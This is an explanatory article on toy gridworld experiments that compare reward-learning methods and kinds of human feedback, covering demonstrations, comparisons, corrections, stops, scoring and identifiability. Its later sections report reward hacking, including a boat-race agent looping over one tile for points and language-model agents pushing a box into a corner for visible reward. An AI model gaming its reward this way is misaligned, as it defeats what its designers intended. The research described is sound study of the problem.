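# Toy environments for comparing reward-learning methods and types of human feedback

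## What a toy reward-learning experiment consists of

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from their feedback. The result is a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how good it is. An agent, such as a robot or a game character, can then plan its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers often test these methods in toy environments, typically a gridworld, which is a small map of square cells where an agent moves one cell at a time. Because they set up the task, they know the right answer and can check which method or kind of feedback comes closest to it.

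The alternative to learning a reward is writing one by hand, which is hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A written reward needs an exact weight for each, and although both of them could drive, they did not believe they could state those weights. They reported that in practice engineers tweak the reward until the behaviour looks right. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, say that for many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem itself.

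Small mistakes in a written reward can also lead to bad behaviour, since the agent optimises whatever reward it receives. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) built three small random tasks and added a bonus to just three moves in each. The best behaviour under the altered rewards ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles under the true ones. The three moves were chosen to do harm, so the results show how few errors can be enough to cause bad behaviour but don't measure how common such errors are.

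People often find it easier to show what they want than to specify it. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks his students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

### A grid small enough to work by hand

A robot moves around a room of six cells, arranged in two rows of three. It starts at the bottom left, its charging dock is at the bottom right, and a rug covers the cell between them. Each cell is a state. The actions are up, down, left and right, and the transitions determine where each action leads. In this room every move succeeds, but transitions can involve chance. In Abbeel and Ng's grids, for example, each move had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

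The robot has two sensible routes. It can cross the rug in two moves, or go around it in four.

Which route is better depends on the reward. Most of these experiments build the reward from features, which are measurable properties of a state or action. The room needs two features, whether the robot is on the rug and whether it has reached the dock. If φ is the list of features and w is the list of their weights, the reward is the weighted sum r = w·φ. Later rewards count for less because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that comes after t moves by γᵗ. The discounted total along a trajectory is its return. The states, actions, transitions and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process.

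A weighted sum has a convenient property: one can add up the features before applying the weights. The discounted feature counts of a trajectory ξ are Φ(ξ) = Σ γᵗφ(sₜ, aₜ), and its return is w·Φ(ξ). With γ = 0.9, a weight of 1 on the dock, and a run that ends on arrival, the room gives these figures:

| Route | Rug count | Dock count | Return if the rug costs 0.5 | Return if the rug costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
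| Across the rug | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Around the rug | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The counts also show why feedback only partly determines the reward. Suppose a teacher walks around the rug. If the teacher chose the better route, the rug's penalty must be at least about 0.17, where the two returns are equal. Any higher penalty fits the behaviour just as well. Doubling every weight also leaves the ranking of routes unchanged, so experimenters usually fix the overall size of w.

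Abbeel and Ng pointed out that the weighted sum can in principle express any reward if every state and action has a separate feature, but each feature adds an unknown weight.

### Four kinds of feedback

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a similar room with a rug to compare different kinds of feedback.

In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task, and the learner treats the behaviour as close to the best available. The alternatives are implicit, since the learner assumes that the teacher could have taken any other route. In a comparison, the teacher sees two trajectories and picks the better one. Even in one small room, a comparison between two trajectories that both end at the goal doesn't show whether reaching the goal is good. A demonstration that reaches the goal does, because some of the routes the teacher could have taken never get there.

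In a correction, the teacher changes the agent's trajectory, for instance by pushing a robot arm away from a table edge, and the learner treats the changed trajectory as better than the original. Stop feedback is cruder. The teacher halts the agent, which suggests that stopping was better than continuing. To calculate a return for stopping, Jeon and colleagues treat a halted robot as one that stays where it is for the rest of the run.

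Jeon and colleagues fit all four into one model, in which the teacher picks from a set of options with varying reliability. Comparisons are now so much more common than the other kinds in language model training that people often use "human feedback" to mean preferences between pairs, as Metz and colleagues observe.

### The standard experiment

An experimenter first chooses a true reward, usually at random, and hides it from the learner. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated 50 gridworlds of 6×6 cells that shared one set of hidden weights but differed in layout. For a second set of maps, with lava, they set the weights by hand: −8 for standing on lava, −2 for standing next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. Other designs don't use shared features. In two of the test grids in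 *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), every cell has its own random reward, so the learner has to infer 64 or 100 numbers instead of a handful.

In most of these experiments, the feedback comes from a simulated teacher, a program that generates feedback from the true reward, rather than from a person. The program gives demonstrations by solving the map under the true reward and following the resulting policy. It makes comparisons by computing two returns and picking the larger. For corrections and stops, it checks the agent's trajectory against the altered or halted version. Experimenters can also make the program fallible. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the simulated teacher picks the better option with a probability that rises with the gap between the two. *CRED* (2026), a study of learning from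 comparisons, simulated ten users with different tastes by drawing 1,000 random sets of weights, sorting them into clusters and giving each user the centre of one cluster.

The learner then infers a reward. Jeon and colleagues used a reward with three weights, one for each colour channel of a cell, and spread candidate weights evenly over the possible range. After each answer, they eliminated every candidate under which the teacher would have chosen differently. Larian and colleagues used a method from Abbeel and Ng that looks for weights under which the teacher's behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin.

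After learning a reward, the learner plans the best policy for it, and the experimenter scores that policy by the true reward. The basic score is regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. In the six-cell room, if the true rug penalty is 0.5, a learner that estimates it at 0.1 will cross the rug and collect 0.36 when it could have collected 0.66, a regret of 0.30. A learner that estimates the penalty at 0.3 will go around the rug and have zero regret, although its estimate is still wrong.

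The error can show up on another map. If the room gains a third row and a wall above the rug, the way around takes six moves and returns only 0.53. The learner estimates that crossing returns 0.54, so it crosses. The true return is 0.36, so the regret is 0.17. Careful experimenters therefore score the learned reward on held-out environments, which are maps they did not use for teaching. Larian and colleagues held out 10 of their 50 maps, while Jeon and colleagues taught on four 25×25 maps and tested on four others. Some experimenters also evaluate the reward directly, for example by reporting how many candidates remain.

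To compare kinds of feedback, the experimenter repeats the whole experiment and changes only the kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues ran ten rounds of questions in which the learner received demonstrations only, comparisons only, or both, and they measured regret after each round.

### What a small map makes possible

The first advantage of a toy environment is exact planning. On a small grid, a program can compute the best achievable return from every cell by value iteration, which updates each cell's value from those of its neighbours until the values settle. Abbeel and Ng did this on maps of 16,384 cells. If the learner then behaves badly, the experimenter can trace the loss to the reward rather than the planner. By contrast, in a separate case study with a robot arm, Jeon and colleagues had to use trajectories that were only locally optimal, because motion planners cannot in general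 find the best one.

A program can also list every trajectory on a small map, which matters for demonstrations because the learner compares each one with all the alternatives. The number of trajectories grows quickly with the size of the map, and a 25×25 grid already has about 32 trillion shortest routes between opposite corners. Jeon and colleagues therefore approximated the full set with a sample, which consisted of the best route under each candidate reward and others they produced by adding noise.

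A known true reward is harder to replace. Besides their grids, Abbeel and Ng used a driving simulator, in which one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The program's driving looked like the demonstration in every style. But without a true reward, they could not compute a score, so they chose among the learned policies by inspection. Metz and colleagues add that where people judge by taste, and inconsistently, there may be no true reward to find.

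The experiment is also repeated, because a single map or hidden reward might favour one method by luck, and simulated runs need little enough compute to average over many of them. Jeon and colleagues averaged over 50 true rewards. Larian and colleagues repeated everything ten times, drawing new maps, rewards and feedback for each run. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), each reported result is an average over 20 random maps of 20×20 cells with teleporting portals. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) generated 30,000 trajectories on a 5×5 grid, across 3,000 arrangements of start, goal and obstacle, to accompany its tests with a simulated robot arm.

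### From early grids to pushes and off-switches

Inverse reinforcement learning, the oldest branch of reward learning, works from demonstrations. Its central difficulty is that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward, an observation that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described exactly which rewards remain. Number the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is action 1. Let R list the reward of each state, and let P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities under action 1 and under some other action a. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every a,

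(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The last part, (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, is the return from each state when the agent copies the expert (I is the identity matrix). The condition requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it for any policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell avoided such trivial solutions by preferring rewards that put a wide gap between the expert's action and the next best, and by penalising large rewards so that most states would get none.

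One test of the method used a grid. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a replication by Shaz-5, the grid had 5×5 cells, with a start at the lower left, a goal at the upper right and a 30% chance of a random move. A second test used the mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley.

Four years later Abbeel and Ng moved to maps of 128×128 cells. They divided each map into 64 blocks with one feature per block, and gave each block a 10% chance of a positive reward. Their new aim was to perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward. Their method guaranteed this, but did not guarantee recovering the reward itself. It needed only a few demonstrated trajectories to come close to the expert, far fewer than programs that copied the expert's actions. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian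 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* handled the ambiguity differently, by computing a probability distribution over rewards instead of selecting one.

Research on learning from comparisons developed separately, and according to Jeon and colleagues, many of its programs learned a policy directly from the answers without estimating a reward. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had the learner construct its own pairs of trajectories to ask about, and Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Learning from corrections came from robotics, where most earlier work had used a person's push only to change the robot's motion. Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues, also in 2017, treated the push as evidence about the reward. The same year Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed the off-switch as a game with a single move, and Jeon and colleagues later extended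 that analysis to whole trajectories.

By 2020, several lines of research had produced the newer kinds of feedback, and Jeon and colleagues used a grid to present them in a common setting. Larian and colleagues have since tested demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops in a single experiment, on maps one cell wider than Ng and Russell's.

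## How demonstrations, comparisons and corrections each narrow down the reward

One experiment can include all four kinds of feedback because the learner interprets each one by assuming what else the teacher could have done. Walking around a rug is evidence that crossing it has lower reward only if the teacher could have crossed it. Jeon and colleagues call each piece of feedback a reward-rational choice, because the teacher tends to pick an option with high reward. To apply the idea to a new kind of feedback, a researcher has to supply a choice set and a grounding.

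### Choice sets and groundings

The choice set C contains the options that the learner assumes the teacher was choosing among. In a comparison, the teacher is shown the options, so the learner has little to assume, but nobody lists all the trajectories that a teacher could have demonstrated instead. Jeon and colleagues point out that an unlisted set gives the learner evidence about thousands of alternatives that the teacher never had to look at. They also point out that the researcher has to guess what those alternatives were, and a wrong guess can produce a wrong reward.

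The grounding ψ turns an option into a trajectory, because only trajectories have a reward that the learner can calculate. Demonstrations and comparisons need no conversion, but an instruction such as "avoid the rug" does. Jeon and colleagues ground it in all the trajectories that reach the goal without touching the rug, and use their average reward. The choice set is then the instructions the teacher might have given, so the learner can draw conclusions from what the teacher left out. For example, a robot could obey "do not go into the water" by standing still, but a teacher who wanted that would probably have asked for it.

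The choice set also depends on the question the teacher is asked. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) defines a type of feedback as a rule that takes the design of a query and returns a choice set with its grounding, so a program that picks its own questions is also picking the choice sets.

### From a choice to a belief about the reward

People don't always pick the best option. Jeon and colleagues therefore give each option a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, a rule known as the Boltzmann model:

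P(c* | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c)))

Here c* is the option the teacher picked, and the sum runs over every option c in C. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0, the teacher is equally likely to pick any option. At β = 1, the teacher is about 2.7 times as likely to pick an option as one whose return is lower by 1. As β grows, the teacher picks the best option almost every time. A negative β would describe a teacher who favours options with lower returns.

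Only differences in return matter in this formula. Adding the same amount to every option's return multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. A choice between two routes that both reach the goal therefore can't show what the goal is worth.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose a teacher's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many probability distributions fit that description. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of these, so using it adds no further assumption about how the teacher chooses. Each value of ε corresponds to one value of β, and a smaller average error means a larger β.

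The learner then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(r | c*) ∝ P(c* | r, C) · P(r)

P(r) is the probability the learner gave to reward r before seeing the feedback. If pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the learner multiplies their probabilities, even when they are of different kinds. In practice, the sum in the denominator is hard to compute for a demonstration because it has one term for every possible trajectory, compared with two terms for a comparison.

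The calculation becomes much simpler if the teacher never errs. As β goes to infinity, the feedback turns into a list of inequalities, r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every c in C. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each one has the form

w·(Φ(chosen) − Φ(alternative)) ≥ 0

where Φ again stands for feature counts. Geometrically, each inequality is a flat cut through the origin of the space of weights, and the learner discards everything on one side of it. Larian and colleagues collect the inequalities from all the feedback and measure the remaining ambiguity as the volume of the feasible reward region, with the length of w capped at 1.

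### Four trajectories and a rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the model with a room in which the reward has three weights, for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. In their example, a comparison between two routes to the goal rules out every reward that makes the rug attractive. A correction rules out those rewards and the ones that make dirt attractive, because some other pushes the teacher could have given would have grazed the rug. A demonstration rules out both groups and the rewards that make the goal unattractive.

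Four trajectories are enough to reproduce this with numbers. A goes around the rug, B crosses two cells of it, C touches its edge and leaves dirt, and D stays at the start. The hidden weights are −1 for each rug cell, −1 for dirt and 2 for the goal, with no discounting.

| Trajectory | Rug | Dirt | Goal | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
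| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each case the teacher favours A. Subtracting B from A gives (−2, 0, 0), so the inequality is −2 × (rug weight) ≥ 0, and the rug's weight cannot be positive. Subtracting C gives the same condition for dirt. Subtracting D gives (0, 0, 1), so the goal's weight cannot be negative. Since the size of the weights doesn't affect behaviour, the share of weight directions that still satisfy the inequalities measures how far the feedback has narrowed down the reward.

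| Feedback | Choice set | Conditions on the weights | Directions left | Chance of choosing A at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A, B | rug ≤ 0 | 1/2 | 0.88 |
| Correction | A, B, C | rug ≤ 0, dirt ≤ 0 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| Demonstration | A, B, C, D | rug ≤ 0, dirt ≤ 0, goal ≥ 0 | 1/8 | 0.61 |

The values in the last column fall because a larger set contains more alternatives to A. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the probability of a choice changes from one candidate reward to another, so a less likely choice is not necessarily weaker evidence. For example, if the goal were worth −2 and the rest of the reward stayed the same, a teacher would still choose A over B with probability 0.88, so the comparison cannot separate the two rewards. In the demonstration, the probability of choosing A would drop from 0.61 to 0.11, because staying at the start would become the best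 option.

A full Bayesian update shows how much teacher error weakens the evidence. Suppose the learner considers eight candidates, one for each combination of plus and minus signs on weights of size 1, 1 and 2, and starts with 12.5% on each. At β = 1, the comparison raises its belief in the true candidate to 22%, the correction to 29% and the demonstration to 44%. If the teacher never erred, the figures would be 25%, 50% and 100%. The demonstration is the most informative in both cases, but error also reduces its figure the most.

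The same β also gives a different average error for each kind of feedback. At β = 1, the teacher's choices fall short of the best return by an average of 0.24 in the comparison, 0.42 in the correction and 0.55 in the demonstration. An experimenter who uses one β for all three therefore does not hold teaching quality constant.

The fractions are simple because B, C and D each differ from A in a single feature. If C had crossed one rug cell as well as leaving dirt, the correction would have left three eighths of the directions instead of a quarter. If C had only been a shorter way across the rug, it would have ruled out nothing that B didn't already rule out. A larger choice set narrows the reward further only when the extra options differ from the chosen one in new ways.

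Even the demonstration determines only the sign of each weight. It is consistent with the true weights (−1, −1, 2), but also with (−3, −1, 2). On a map where the only route to the goal crosses one rug cell, that route has a return of 1 under the true weights, so the robot should take it, but a robot using the other weights would stay at home because the return would be −1.

### Two readings of a correction

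Suppose the robot was following B, and the teacher pushed it onto A. In the table above, the learner assumed that the teacher had considered every available push, including one that would have produced C. A more cautious reading is that the teacher meant only that A is better than B. Jeon and colleagues list this reading separately as "improvement". The choice set then contains only A and B, so the condition on dirt disappears and the correction leaves half of the directions, as the comparison did.

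The teacher's action is the same in both cases, but whether it leaves a quarter or a half of the possible rewards depends on which options the researcher assumes the teacher had.

In a third model, from *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the choice set for a correction contains every change that would turn the original trajectory into another one. If the learner compared the teacher's change with all of these, D would be among the alternatives, and the correction would leave an eighth, the same as a demonstration.

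This matters for any experiment that ranks kinds of feedback. Larian and colleagues use the cautious reading, so in their work a correction supplies one inequality, like a comparison. The two differ only in which pairs of trajectories the learner gets to compare. They model a demonstration as a series of choices, one in each state, where the chosen action has to be at least as good as every other action. With four actions per cell, a demonstration of four moves supplies up to twelve inequalities. They find that demonstrations narrow the reward more per query than corrections, partly because of this difference in how they model the feedback. A person who performs a whole task probably does reveal more than one who fixes a detail, but the size of the gap depends on the model as well as on the teacher.

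Some learners mix the two readings. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train a neural network to score a corrected stretch of motion above the robot's original and above random smooth distortions of the correction. They likewise compare each demonstration with distorted copies of itself instead of with every possible trajectory. In the rug room, that could make a demonstration less informative. If every distorted copy still ended at the goal, the learner would have no alternative like D and would get no direct evidence that the goal is good.

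### How a push becomes a trajectory

On a grid, a program can simply swap one route for another. A person who pushes a robot arm touches it at one moment, and the learner has to work out what that means for the rest of the motion. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, had developed a way to bend a stretch of the robot's future path in response to a single force, without changing the reward. In 2017 Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, used the same idea as a grounding. If ξ_R is the robot's planned trajectory, the trajectory the person is assumed to want is

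ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U

U is a list with the push at the moment of contact and zeros everywhere else, μ scales the size of the change, and the matrix A determines how the push spreads to neighbouring points.

In a simple example, an arm carries a mug at a constant height through seven points, and a person pushes it down by 3 cm at the middle one. The two end points stay fixed. If A measures plain distance between trajectories, the five points between them drop by 0, 0, 3, 0 and 0 cm. If A measures changes in velocity, each point is tied to its neighbours and the drops are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 cm. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) used the velocity version in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a longer account of the method, while the 2017 experiments used one based on acceleration.

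The choice of A changes what the learner concludes. Suppose the reward adds a fixed weight for each centimetre a point moves closer to the table, summed over the points, and subtracts a penalty for each unit of squared step length, which discourages jerky motion. The plain version brings the points 3 cm closer in total and adds 18 to the sum of squared step lengths. The velocity version brings them 9 cm closer and adds only 6. If the changed trajectory is better than the original, the weight per centimetre must be at least 6 times the penalty in the plain version and at least two thirds of it in the velocity version. The same push therefore gives two lower bounds that differ by a factor of nine.

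Bajcsy and colleagues began with the wide reading of a correction. In their model, the probability of a push rises with the reward of the behaviour it leads to and falls with the effort it takes, and computing that probability means weighing it against every other push. That is too slow for a robot that has to react while someone is holding its arm, so they approximated the sum over alternatives by looking only at the neighbourhood of the robot's own trajectory. The alternatives then drop out, and the probability becomes

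P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ≈ exp(w·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

where λ is the cost of effort. Together with a starting estimate of the weights, this yields a simple update, in which α sets the size of the step:

w ← w + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The only comparison left is with what the robot was going to do, so a method that starts from the wide reading ends up with the cautious one, for reasons of speed. A push from B to A lowers the rug's weight by 2α and leaves the other weights unchanged.

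In simulation, Losey and colleagues found a negligible difference in performance between the approximation and a slower, more complete solution. The 2017 study tested the approximation with people, who corrected a seven-joint arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or passing over a laptop. Participants spent less effort and less time pushing when the arm learned from them than when it returned to its original path after each push. The experimenters had shown participants the behaviour to aim for, so the study tested whether the robot could learn a known goal, not whether people's pushes reflect their own preferences.

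### When the teacher only partly fixes the problem

The effort term is a reason to prefer the cautious reading. Suppose the teacher prefers C' to A, but reaching C' takes a longer push. They may stop at A because the improvement isn't worth the extra effort. A learner using the wide reading would then wrongly conclude that A is at least as good as C'. The learner can still safely infer that A is better than the robot's original B, because B required no effort, so a teacher who pushed must have thought A was better by at least enough to justify the effort.

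The same problem arises when a user edits a language model's draft. A developer can train on the edited text as a demonstration, or on the pair as a comparison in which the edited version is better. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) proved in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that the first method has an extra error when edits leave the text far from ideal. The second avoids that error but needs drafts varied enough to cover the relevant alternatives.

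They then simulated two kinds of user with another language model. A strong user fixed everything they disliked about a draft, and a weak user fixed only some of it. The score was the amount of editing a strong user still had to do after training, relative to response length. On summaries, the untrained model scored 0.95. Training on the strong user's edits as demonstrations improved this to 0.54, while training on pairs worsened it to 1.08. With the weak user's edits, demonstrations gave 0.93 and pairs gave 0.83.

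The demonstration reading collapsed with a weak user, as expected from the argument about effort. The advantage of pairs in that case is less certain, because the demonstration result varied by 0.19 between runs, and the two methods were nearly level when Misra and colleagues tested them with a different simulated user. On emails, pairs did better with both kinds of user, so the better reading depends on the task as well as on how thoroughly people edit.

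### Pushes that change several features at once

A correction often changes more than the teacher intended. Suppose someone pushes the robot off the rug in a hurry, and it moves from B to C instead of to A. The feature counts change by (−2, 1, 0). Treating the correction as an inequality is harmless because it only requires C to be at least as good as B, which is true under the hidden weights. The update rule correctly lowers the rug's weight by 2α, but it also raises the weight on dirt by α, even though the teacher did not want more dirt.

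If the teacher then pushes again, from C to A, the second update corrects the mistake, but until then the robot plans with the wrong weight. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes this as a general feature of earlier methods that learn during the task, because they compare each correction with the robot's previous behaviour and treat it as independent, even if a person meant several pushes to work together.

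Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is about one feature. The learner updates only the weight of the feature that the person most likely meant to change. In their simplified version, this is the feature that changed most. In the example, the learner would lower the weight on the rug and leave the weight on dirt unchanged. This fails if the person meant to change two features at once, or if the accidental change is larger than the intended one.

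Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, change the feedback instead of the update. The robot repeats the same motion while the teacher moves objects around until the motion is acceptable. Because the robot's path stays the same, only the objects that moved can explain the improvement. They tested this in a scene where a laptop stood next to a cup and only the laptop mattered. When they gave feedback by moving the arm, all four models they tested assigned a high cost to the area around both objects, and none linked the cost to the laptop. When they moved the laptop instead, a model with hand-designed measures of the distance between the gripper and each object learned something close to the true cost. Two others marked too wide an area as costly, and the fourth, an older method, still failed. Ngui and colleagues produced the feedback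 themselves, so the study doesn't show whether people would choose to move the laptop or the arm.

Moving the arm changes its distances to both the laptop and the cup, so the learner gets one inequality on a combination of two weights. Moving the laptop gives an inequality on one weight alone.

### Stop feedback

When a teacher can only halt the robot, the choice set contains two options, stopping it or letting it continue. Each stop gives the learner one inequality, which usually involves several features at once. If the teacher halts the robot at the start of route B, the learner concludes that D is at least as good as B. This rules out half of the weight directions, but the remaining ones include rewards that penalize the rug and others that penalize the goal. B and D have equal returns under the hidden weights, so a teacher would stop the robot only half the time.

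The grounding creates a further problem because the halted robot stays put for the rest of the run. Suppose the teacher reacts late and stops the robot just after it enters the first rug cell, with five steps to go. The halted trajectory has six counts of rug and never reaches the goal, whereas carrying on would have meant two counts of rug and the goal. With the hidden weights and β = 1, the model gives this stop a probability of about 0.25%, although an anxious person might press the button at just that moment. A learner that assumes an error-free teacher would have to conclude that the goal's weight is at most four times the rug's, so if the rug is bad, the goal must be at least four times as bad.

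## How a learned reward is scored

Experimenters can score a learned reward by the regret of the behaviour it produces, on the teaching map or on held-out maps. They can also score the reward itself, by the size of the feasible reward region or by the distance between the learned and true rewards. A method can do well on one of these scores and badly on another.

### Regret on one map and on others

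In the six-cell room, a learner with the wrong rug penalty had zero regret until the layout changed. An error can also stay hidden until moves become less reliable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two rewards for a 3×3 grid, Path and Cliff, which have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a different row, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a cell worth −4. An experimenter who tested only with reliable moves could wrongly conclude that the two rewards were equivalent.

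Testing on held-out maps reveals more errors, but only those that matter on the maps chosen. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a neural network to predict the reward in an 11×11 grid, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the single goal. The agent covers the goal when it arrives, and the network had learned to output 0 when a goal was visible and about 1 when none was. On a new map with two goals, one was always visible, so the network gave roughly 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less everywhere else. An agent trained on these rewards still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal remained the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned reward would fail completely on a map with an object that deletes the goals, since the agent would head for that object.

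### The size of the feasible region

An experimenter can measure the size of the feasible reward region without planning a route or choosing test maps, but this measure counts all the remaining wrong rewards equally, whether or not they would change the agent's behaviour.

In the six-cell room with the rug, the robot goes around the rug whenever its estimate of the rug's penalty is above about 0.17. Suppose the true penalty is 0.5, and one method narrows it to between 0.2 and 1 while another narrows it to between 0.1 and 0.6. The second range is smaller, but it includes penalties below 0.17, which would send the robot across the rug. Every penalty in the first range sends the robot around it, so the first method guarantees zero regret in this room.

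Larian and colleagues found a similar reversal. With five queries of each kind on a small grid, stops left the largest feasible region of the four kinds of feedback. On the maps with lava, stops led to lower held-out regret than comparisons when the queries were chosen at random. Stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, which had by far the largest weight, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. The two results come from different maps, so the choice of score may not be the only cause of the reversal.

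They also report constraint coverage, the number of distinct inequalities the feedback supplied divided by the number available from the teaching maps. Randomly chosen demonstrations had low coverage but did comparatively well on held-out regret. Coverage counts an inequality even if others already imply it, so low coverage doesn't necessarily mean a poor reward.

### Reward shaping in a corridor

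Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why the most direct way to compare a learned reward with the true one, subtracting their values, fails. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but leaves every preference between policies unchanged. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs have nearly equal values, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

Rewards can also differ in a less obvious way without affecting behaviour. For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a three-cell corridor. Each move gives a reward of −1, and entering cell 3 gives an extra 10 and ends the episode. With no discounting, the direct route has a return of −1 + 9 = 8. A route that goes back once from cell 2 to cell 1 has a return of 6.

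Potential shaping assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each cell and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is 1. With a potential of 20 on cell 2 and 0 on the others, the rewards become:

| Move or route | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | −1 | 19 |
| 2 → 1 | −1 | −21 |
| 2 → 3 | 9 | −11 |
| Direct route | 8 | 8 |
| One detour | 6 | 6 |

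The agent gains reward on entering cell 2 and loses the same amount on leaving, so the totals of complete episodes stay the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies on every map.

A teacher who compares complete episodes would therefore give the same answers under both rewards. A teacher who compares fragments would give different answers, because the step from 2 to 3 is better than the step from 1 to 2 under the original reward and worse under the shaped one. Comparing fragments can thus distinguish the two rewards, but this doesn't change which route an agent plans. If an experimenter scores methods by subtracting reward values, a method that learns from fragments gets credit for information that doesn't reduce regret.

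### A visible reward and a hidden one

A bonus that the agent gets to keep can change its behaviour, and is not potential shaping. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a boat race in which the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise. The agent is meant to complete laps, but it can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one tile. With potential shaping, moving back would take away the points it had gained.

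The boat race was one of a set of small maps for testing safety problems. Each map had a reward that the agent received and a hidden performance function that measured what the designers wanted. In the boat race, the hidden function measured progress around the track. Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and on four of the maps both earned high reward while scoring poorly on the hidden function.

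On another map, a box blocks the direct path to the goal. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), pushing the box into a corner earns a visible reward of 45, while a detour that leaves it movable earns 43. The hidden function subtracts 10 points for the corner, so it scores these routes 35 and 43. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents on this map. They averaged 32.3 on the visible reward and 22.8 on the hidden one, a gap close to the full 10-point penalty.

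The environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* separate the reward given to an agent from a performance function, which represents what the designers intended. Reward-learning experiments similarly distinguish a learned reward from the true one. Leike and colleagues suggested learning the performance function from human feedback as a possible way to address mismatches between the two functions. They left reward-learning problems out of the set because they found them harder to express as gridworlds.

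### What unlimited data cannot determine

A reward is partially identifiable if several candidates would remain even after unlimited feedback. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which candidates remain for different kinds of data. In the table, a noisy teacher is one whose errors follow the Boltzmann model exactly, with a known β.

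| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of fragments, noisy teacher | Only the rewards of impossible moves |
| Comparisons of complete episodes, noisy teacher | Shaping that gives every starting cell the same potential, and the rewards of moves the agent can never reach |
| Policy of a noisy demonstrator | Any shaping, and how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of a move |
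| Policy of a perfect demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

The corridor illustrates the condition on starting cells. Comparisons of complete episodes can't detect the potential of 20 on cell 2 if every episode starts in cell 1, but they can if some start in cell 2. Going straight to the goal from cell 2 earns 9 under the original reward, slightly more than the 8 for the direct route from cell 1. Under the shaped reward, the route from cell 2 earns −11, while the route from cell 1 still earns 8.

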